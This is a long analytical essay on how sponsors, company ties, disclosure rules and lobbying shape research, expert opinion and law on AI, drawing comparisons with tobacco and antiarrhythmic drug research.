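A sponsor can change a debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, and 50 hold view A and 50 hold view B. A sponsor who likes A gives 20 of the A-holders enough money to write three papers each. The A-holders now write 90 papers (20 × 3 + 30) and the B-holders still write 50. A's share of the literature rises from 50% to 64%, although the researchers are still evenly split.

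The effect can then compound. If five researchers from each side retire, and newcomers pick up views in proportion to the papers they read, about 6.4 of the ten replacements will hold A. After a few such rounds, overall opinion has shifted toward A without any researcher changing their mind.

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that this happened with antiarrhythmic drugs, which doctors once prescribed widely in the hope that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and another researcher, Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, a test that took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the quick method. The researchers who used it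 published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the standard even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

The two researchers' careers are hard to explain as corruption. Morganroth recommended the same method before and after he worked with the companies. Winkle took their money but still identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies then cancelled his contracts.

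Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers to find out whether a sponsor could mislead a whole field just by choosing whom to fund. The researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. Each researcher tests whichever treatment currently looks better, shares the results and updates their beliefs. Their methods differ, and some make the worse treatment look better. Researchers leave at random, and each newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, usually a productive one. The sponsor, whose product is the worse treatment, pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favors it enough. Being paid doesn't itself change any researcher's beliefs, yet even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made this worse. The effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same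 method, because the sponsor had no basis for choosing among them.

An independent public agency that funded the most productive researchers made the bias worse, because the sponsor had already made its favourites productive. The agency did better when it ignored work the sponsor had paid for, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real agency could identify all such work. They also think it unrealistic that the simulated sponsor knew from the start whose methods would suit it. In their own model, the sponsor has to learn this from published results, but it still pulls the field towards the wrong answer. Adding a second funder that chooses researchers at random largely cancels the effect.

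These simulations show that selection can be enough, but not how strong it is in any real field. Their results also don't depend on the sponsor being a company. AI forecasting methods vary widely, with trend lines and expert panels giving dates decades apart, and a philanthropist or an investor could fund whichever method gives the answer they find convincing. If that method is right, selection will bring the field to the truth sooner. Either way, selection makes the number of people who agree weaker evidence than it looks.

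### Questions, data and computing power

A sponsor can also shape opinion by choosing which questions get studied, without influencing the answers. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Inactivity does contribute, but the more researchers study it, the less attention sugar gets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies do something similar when they support research on users' behaviour instead of the companies' own designs. They give the example of a Facebook study which argued that users were more responsible for polarisation than the platform's algorithm.

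Nonprofit funders also choose which questions get studied. A donor who fears extinction will pay for research on AI that escapes control, and a civil-rights foundation will pay for research on discrimination. Both may get excellent work, but if one funder has ten times the money, the public will learn much more about the danger it studies and may assume that danger is more serious.

Companies' control of data gives them a power that philanthropists mostly lack. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider this control the main difference between technology and earlier industries, because technology products themselves collect the evidence of their effects on people. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow what spread on its platforms. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

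Access on a company's terms also causes problems. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had written several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identifiable political preferences. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose. During research on the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory's chimneys only while someone measures its pollution. The tense election gave Meta another obvious reason to act, but the results still described an unusual period.

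AI companies hold similar information about how people use their models, and also own the models and much of the computing power that outsiders need to test them. An evaluator such as METR can refuse a company's money and still need its permission for access. The contract that stopped Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role in FrontierMath is a small example of what a company can ask for in return. Philanthropists can buy computing time for researchers they like but can't give them access to unreleased models.

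### Amplification and silence

Sponsors can make an honest finding more prominent by paying for conferences, press work or fellowships. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the tobacco industry sponsored six of the 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings were published between 1965 and 1993. Across all 11, 46% of the articles agreed with the industry that tobacco smoke was not harmful, compared with 20% of a sample of journal articles. The symposium articles were not peer-reviewed, but the industry cited them as if they were ordinary scientific papers.

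Opinion can also look lopsided because papers on one side are missing, and a reader who counts papers can't tell this from a sponsor paying for extra papers on the other side. In the example with 100 researchers, if the sponsor pays for nothing extra but 22 of the 50 B-papers never appear, A has 50 of the 78 papers, which is again 64%.

Sometimes a funder deliberately keeps research quiet. In 2025 four current or former Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children in virtual reality, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some of the data. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect children's privacy. People also stay silent without being told to, as when a safety group that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff decides to criticise some other company first. Silence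 is probably the hardest route to study, because there is no record of a report that nobody wrote.

### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Critics of AI companies often compare them to tobacco companies because tobacco is the best-documented case of an industry manipulating science. By 1950 medical journals had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which was supposed to pay for independent research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill had persuaded the companies' chief executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, partly because it would amplify existing sceptics.

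The companies went well beyond selection. Bero reports that from 1966 their lawyers took over many of the committee's funding decisions. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany and did not publish its finding that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. An industry law firm managed a study of Japanese couples, and an industry consultant published it under his own name. One of the Japanese investigators later showed that the consultant had left out data that would have changed the conclusion. In notes from a 1988 industry meeting, the stated purpose of such work is "to keep the controversy alive".

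Bero and a colleague, Deborah Barnes, also examined 106 review articles on passive smoking to see what predicted the conclusion that it was harmless. Having an author connected to the tobacco industry multiplied the odds of that conclusion by 88. Neither the review's quality nor peer review predicted it. The sample was small for such a lopsided split, so the true multiple could be anywhere from 16 to 477, but even 16 is a large effect.

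The tobacco comparison fits AI best on harms that already exist. Like tobacco companies, AI companies study their own products, decide which results to publish, support outside academics and make voluntary safety promises. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a paper on lessons from tobacco, cites a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies promoted voluntary codes they knew to be ineffective, partly to prevent binding rules. AI companies' safety frameworks may serve the same purpose, but the tobacco document is not evidence either way.

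The tobacco comparison fits the argument over extinction much less well. Tobacco companies denied a danger when doctors could already count the deaths it caused, while several AI companies publicly warn of a danger that nobody has yet observed. Tobacco companies also wanted much the same thing from government, whereas money from the AI industry supports both sides of the fight over regulation. Bero expects public-health groups to have too little money for expensive campaigns, but AI safety philanthropists can afford them. She also notes that public-health groups tend to emphasise harm just as industries tend to minimise it.

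We know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits forced them to release millions of internal documents. No comparable archive exists for AI companies, or for the foundations that fund their critics. If their tactics resemble the tobacco industry's, that is a reason to look for evidence of intent, but not a substitute for it.

### How much to discount

A listener who can't check a claim has to decide how much to trust the person making it. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. If someone begins by thinking a claim as likely true as false, then after hearing a statement in its favour their belief should be

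*p* / (*p* + *q*),

where *p* is the chance that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, and *q* is the chance that they would make it if it were false.

Suppose a speaker with no stake in AI says "no serious risk" with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.2 if it is false. Hearing this should raise a listener's belief that there is no serious risk from 50% to 82%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) is about 0.82. A speaker who profits from reassurance says it with probability 0.98 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, so the listener's belief should rise only to 62%. The table also shows the effect of a warning from each speaker. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

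| Speaker | Statement | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Listener's belief in it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | No serious risk | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Profits from reassurance | No serious risk | 0.98 | 0.6 | 62% |
| No stake | Serious risk | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Profits from reassurance | Serious risk | 0.4 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Profits from warnings | Serious risk | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |

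A warning from someone who profits from reassurance is more convincing than the same warning from a neutral observer, because that person would almost never give it without a good reason. If warnings also benefit the speaker, for instance by advertising a product's power or attracting donations, the same warning is very weak evidence. To decide how much to discount, a listener therefore needs to know which way the speaker's interest points, and people disagree about this for AI companies. A listener who thinks the last two rows are equally likely to describe a company should average their probabilities, which gives 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.31), or 68%.

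The same arithmetic applies to selection, where a sponsor chooses which honest speaker the public hears. Suppose a sponsor can consult ten independent experts, each as reliable as the neutral speaker, and puts one who says there is no serious risk on television. If the risk is real, each expert has a 20% chance of saying this, so the chance that at least one of the ten will is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. If there is no serious risk, the sponsor is practically certain to find one. A listener who starts out 50% confident that there is no serious risk should therefore rise only to 53%. The expert's honest opinion tells the listener almost nothing, because the sponsor could almost always have found someone who held it.

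To measure how much readers discount research for conflicts of interest, Barrios and colleagues gave economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of findings, asked how far they believed them, and then revealed a randomly chosen conflict. Trust fell by 28% on average. They estimate that readers already expected some papers to have conflicts and that, after adjusting for this, a conflicted paper has 39% less power to change a reader's mind. In the example above, a discount of that size would take the listener to about 69%, between the neutral speaker's 82% and the interested speaker's 62%. An article in ProMarket accepts the logic of such a discount but questions the method used to estimate the share of conflicted studies. The percentages also depend on how the researchers converted answers such as "somewhat" into numbers, so the comparisons between types of conflict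 are more reliable than the totals.

Those comparisons suggest that people care less about the amount of money than public arguments about AI funding imply. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Control over data mattered more. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when the company had waived that right. Barrios and colleagues think this pattern fits motivated reasoning better than outright bribery. But these results are evidence of what readers suspect, not of how sponsors actually influence research.

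### Why a stake does not refute an argument

These discounts apply to testimony, meaning claims that a listener accepts because of who makes them, but not to arguments the listener can check. Anthropic stood to gain a lot from the publicity when Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer could check every line of the proof. Newman's arithmetical objection to *AI 2027* would be just as sound if a chip company had paid for it.

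Most public claims about AI combine parts that outsiders can check with parts they must take on trust, and a listener needs to discount only the latter for funding. If a company reports that its model failed to help novices build a weapon, outsiders can judge whether the test was a good one, but they may have to trust that the company ran it as described and didn't leave out other tests.

Some industry scientists reject discounting altogether. Holman and Bruner quote chemists who call it "completely irrational", because company and university researchers have the same training and often the same mentors. This is a good defence of the individual scientist, but it doesn't address the problem of selection. A reader could check every published paper on antiarrhythmic drugs, find nothing wrong, and still not know about the studies that nobody funded.

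### Does disclosure help?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosing them to the audience. This can work only if people disclose, and just 2% of the economists whom Barrios and colleagues surveyed thought their profession did so properly. In technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's list of those it had funded, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, because a grant may produce no papers or several.

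Experiments have found different effects when readers learn of a conflict of interest. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, randomly gave hospital clinicians one of two descriptions of a fictional antidepressant study. Those who read that the lead investigator had several conflicts rated the study about 31% less credible. But Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence of a large effect when they tested French general practitioners with abstracts of drug trials. The results differ perhaps because a vivid list of conflicts is harder to overlook than a line in an abstract.

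The effect also looks modest outside experiments. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that medical articles with disclosed conflicts received more citations, at least partly because drug companies seek out better researchers. In another test, according to Barrios and colleagues, disclosure made an article 7% to 16.5% less likely to be recommended by a service for family doctors.

Disclosure can even leave listeners worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people discount too little for a conflict they know about, while disclosure may make the adviser feel free to exaggerate more. Suppose an adviser inflates an estimate by 10 points without disclosure and by 30 with it. If the listener takes off 15 points only after disclosure, the listener's error grows from 10 points to 15. Some later experiments were more encouraging, but Cain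 and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure worked best where the experimenters had made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose, which is true of few people in the AI debate.

Listeners are also more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own professional circles. Barrios and colleagues told economists that a researcher who wrote about a financial trading strategy had received $1 million in consulting fees from a firm that used such strategies. Trust fell by 36% among economists who study industry and competition, but by only 15% among those who study finance. When the conflicted researcher was an expert witness in a competition case, the competition economists were more forgiving than the finance economists. If people in the AI debate behave the same way, a safety researcher will find it easier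 to discount a paper funded by a16z than one funded by Coefficient Giving.

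## Has industry money changed what AI researchers study and say?

Industry helps fund a large share of AI research, and company researchers work on a somewhat different mix of topics from university researchers. It is still unknown whether the money changes researchers' conclusions, because the large studies count authors, grants and citations but don't compare findings. Where experts work predicts fairly well how much they trust AI companies, but it is a poor predictor of how likely they think extinction is. The most direct evidence that companies control what researchers say comes from a few leaked documents and employment contracts.

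### How common company ties are

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for links to 14 large technology companies. Among professors whose funding they could establish, 52% had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. When they also counted student fellowships, internships and past jobs, the figure rose to 84%. But 119 professors had published too little about their funding to classify, so the share of all 267 with any of these ties could be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

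In Abdalla and Abdalla's audit, 58% of the professors who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was known had taken company money directly. The share was the same for all professors working on AI (48 of 83), so the audit gives no sign that companies singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla recorded ties as of early 2020 and counted a single internship the same as years of grants. They did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, and they said they could not prove that companies intended to influence anyone.

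*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author who worked for a company. The share stayed below a quarter until 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg treat every such paper as having a conflict of interest, whatever its findings, so their figures measure companies' presence, not their influence. The figures also miss professors who take company grants but list only a university. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had authors from outside industry, which makes it hard to divide the field into industry and non-industry researchers.

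The association that runs the field's main conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Many authors don't declare them even when journals require it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Public records revealed recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X for 49% of the papers, but only 20% mentioned a tie anywhere. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

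These figures are probably too low. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of some journal editors and found that only 14% of the years in which those editors had company funding appeared in the records. The estimate is rough and comes from social media research, but it suggests that any study of AI funding that relies on what authors choose to acknowledge may also undercount industry ties.

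### More citations for company-funded papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to sort 49,811 papers by funding source. The papers came from ten leading AI conferences and were published between 2018 and 2022. Companies had funded 10% of them and public bodies or nonprofits 51%, while the rest acknowledged no funding. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged none.

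Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups. This comparison is misleading because it sets a different threshold for each group using the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The medians are a better guide, and they do show a large gap.

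The gap doesn't show that industry funding leads to more citations. Companies may support researchers who are already well known, or papers that introduce tools many researchers then cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The correlation between funding type and citations was also only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

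Their other two findings are weaker still. They call company-funded research insular because the share of its citations going to other company-funded papers was about two percentage points above the average for all three groups. But the other two groups disproportionately cited papers with their own type of funding to an even greater degree, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three. They also found that company-funded papers cite newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years compared with 4.92 for publicly funded papers, a difference of about seven weeks.

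### What companies choose to study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the topics that companies and universities study. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and used an AI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. Safety made up 16% of the companies' research and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

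Strauss and colleagues accuse the companies of neglecting what happens after release, because only 4% of company papers dealt with risky uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The share of university papers was only 6%, so this neglect is not limited to industry. Misinformation came up in about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers, while hallucinations and other errors came up in 0.8% of university papers and 1.6% of company papers. Errors put off paying customers, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people, so this difference fits a commercial explanation. However, the company figures represent the equivalent of only eight papers on misinformation and 24 on errors.

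Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' interest in alignment both to commercial incentives and to the influence of people who fear extinction, whose ideas gave rise to much alignment research. Counting papers can't separate these causes. The Omidyar Network, one of the leaders of the Humanity AI coalition, helped pay for their work, and its interests match their conclusion. Their counts may still be right, and other researchers can repeat them.

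Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media research. Papers with company ties were unusually common among studies of why users share false headlines and unusually rare among studies of how the platforms work. The team acknowledges that companies may have changed researchers' priorities or backed people who already had those priorities.

None of these counts include research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues noticed that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company might be withholding work for competitive reasons.

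To test whether funding influences conclusions, researchers would have to compare company-funded and independent papers on the same question, as reviewers of drug trials do. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following individual authors before and after they join a company, which would help to show whether their views changed or they already held them. They have published their data so that others can try.

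### A dispute over undisclosed ties

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Five of its seventeen authors had company roles that the article did not mention, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell pointed out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. AI rules could affect all of these businesses.

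In a note added to the article in October 2024, the authors acknowledged that several of them had unlisted affiliations and said they were expressing only their personal views. They did not say who had these ties or with which companies, so Casper and colleagues still consider the conflicts undisclosed.

Their complaint about disclosure seems right. A legislator who reads a call for more evidence before regulation would want to know that one of its authors runs AI research at Meta. But Casper and colleagues also compare such calls to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. The affiliations only weakly support that comparison, because they list no company ties for the other twelve authors, who signed the same text.

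Their main objection to the article, which doesn't depend on who wrote it, is that companies control much of the evidence about AI's risks, so a government that waits for strong evidence before regulating may never get it. Rules that force companies to reveal what they know might have to come first.

### Does an employer predict an expert's view?

If employers influence what experts think about AI risk, company researchers should give different answers from university researchers, although the same gap could appear if companies and universities attract people with different views. Three large surveys allow a comparison. An appendix to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* splits some of its 2023 answers by sector. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 American experts for the Pew Research Center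 in 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, received answers from 4,260 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024.

| Answer | Universities | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad | 5% | 5% | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | McClain and colleagues |
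| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | Pew Research Center |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work | 47% | 43% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Hype is the main worry about AI | 4% | 7% | O'Donovan and colleagues |

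Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction seem to depend little on whether they work in industry or academia. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia, so both characteristics predicted answers better than sector did. Industry and academic researchers gave equal medians, but these could hide some disagreement because people tend to answer in round numbers. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving an extremely good outcome a median chance of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics.

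The largest gap concerns trust in companies. Some of it may reflect university experts' more general distrust of institutions, since they also had less confidence in the government. The rest could arise because industry experts are loyal to their employers or have inside knowledge of them, or because people who distrust companies avoid working for them.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than academics to say the public worries too much about AI. But some of the company researchers' views did not suit their employers. Although AI companies would save a great deal of money if they could train on other people's work without permission, these researchers were almost as likely as academics to want permission to be required. They were also more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry.

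This evidence is thin. Only 15% of the people contacted answered the 2023 survey, and 7.6% answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. "Company" in these surveys covers businesses of every kind, so the answers may not reflect the views of people at frontier companies, who have the most money at stake. Pew had too few respondents from nonprofits to report them separately, so we can't tell from its survey whether working for a safety group predicts an expert's views. Field, who recruited safety researchers, had only about 18 respondents from industry. All the answers predate the advances of 2026.

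A survey's sponsor can also affect the result through the choice of questions. The safety funder Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, in which researchers estimated the probability of human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that approach. They asked respondents to name their single biggest worry, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misuse. The 3% also leaves out answers about alignment, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. Including them would bring the total to as much as 12%.

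### What companies let their staff say

Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult policy and public relations staff when they wrote about certain topics. The documents are direct evidence that Google tried to influence how its researchers presented their work, but they don't show how many papers changed as a result.

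Google had a more public dispute with Timnit Gebru in December 2020. Managers wanted her and her colleagues to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or remove Google employees' names from it, and said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru says Google fired her after she objected, while Google said she had resigned. The paper came out the following year, and the dispute probably made it far more famous.

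In December 2025, Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after warning colleagues that its economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement without seeing the research OpenAI chose not to publish.

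OpenAI also used its employees' shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to disparage it, and to keep the promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises.

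Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose so much is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, but not that his forecasts are accurate. The agreements are more important for their effect on the people who did sign. Until Vox reported on them, the public could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

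In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing such promises on matters of risk, and to let staff report worries anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, evidently because they feared consequences, although this doesn't prove that OpenAI would have punished them.

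### What leavers and dissenters can show

Geoffrey Hinton said that he left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. That March, while still an employee, he had said in a television interview that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He spoke much more freely after leaving, so the job probably had restrained him somewhat, even without any order from Google. But he also said that his opinion had changed in the months before he left as language models improved, so we can't attribute the whole difference between his earlier and later statements to his departure.

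Other people have disagreed with their employers and stayed. Yann LeCun criticised language models for years while Meta, then his employer, spent billions of dollars on them. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's legal demands for information from nonprofits that had opposed it. He prefaced his criticism with "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

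Cases like these show that people who work for AI companies can publicly depart from the company's position. They don't show how many colleagues agree but keep quiet, since the people who speak out are often senior, financially secure or about to leave. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, a competitor. He may have chosen Anthropic because he already held this view, but working there also gave him a financial reason to express it.

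## How have companies and their critics influenced AI law?

AI companies have helped weaken several AI laws, some of which their critics helped write. In a few cases, legislators have said whose advice led to a change. More often, companies lobbied and lawmakers later did something the companies liked, which does not prove the lobbying caused it.

### How capture might happen

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a harmful policy as regulatory capture only if industry influence led to it. For their paper, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, they held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States.

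Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies can do this by telling officials that regulation would let China win, for example, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that becomes the starting point for a law. Experts in 13 interviews named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten interviews covered companies' influence on academics, and nine covered their control of information about their own models. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Only four experts thought donations were important, but the interviews took place before the industry's super PACs became large.

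Accusations of capture usually concern big companies that ask for strict rules to keep out small ones. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the largest firms will shape any early law written for a new technology, and that courts should rely on general law about fraud and injury instead. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of them thought AI developers had no reason to try this yet because they had not managed to commercialise their products. Developers have since done so, and that reason no longer applies.

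Most of the interviewees, none of whom worked for an AI developer, did not think companies had captured US AI policy. Their answers show what informed people suspected in early 2024, not how well each channel works. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had received money from Open Philanthropy for work on AI, so the study has a possible conflict of interest.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, most often attempts to frame the debate or to get around existing law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They urge the public to treat capture as an emergency, but state that they did not measure how much of it occurs. Many of their instances would not meet Wei's definition, since a company can make this argument and still fail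 to get the policy it wants.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One, a nonprofit that studies money in politics, collected individual companies' disclosures for the second quarter of 2026. Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

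Meta's lobbying spending has barely changed since the third quarter of 2025, when it was $5.8 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Spending by AI specialists is growing faster from a lower base. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)).

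POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups evidently count differently, so combining their numbers would not measure growth accurately.

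Company lobbying totals also cover every subject a company lobbies on, which for Meta includes privacy, online safety and digital taxes. Headcounts have the same weakness, but they give some idea of access. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Advocacy groups have far fewer. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by the consumer group Public Citizen that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

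Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He exaggerates, because Anthropic outspends OpenAI and has lobbied for some binding rules. It is also hard to tell whether spending shapes legislation or responds to it, because spending tends to rise when a government threatens a company's business. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills since January 2025, and a company may hire more lobbyists because a bill is already advancing.

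### Who supplies the evidence

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped the statements by theme and found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. She argues that industry witnesses supplied these ideas, that senators adopted them, and that this made a slowdown look impossible. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

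The transcripts are better evidence that senators and executives shared these ideas than of who started them. Leach quotes both an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker using the metaphor of AI as a genie out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, predicted the largest benefits, worth at least $14 quadrillion.

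Leach also writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". In her own list of 21 witnesses, only eight have a purely industry label. Including academics with company ties and former employees brings the total to 13, but several of those, including Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and the OpenAI whistleblower William Saunders, came to criticise the companies, so most of the witnesses were not on the industry's side.

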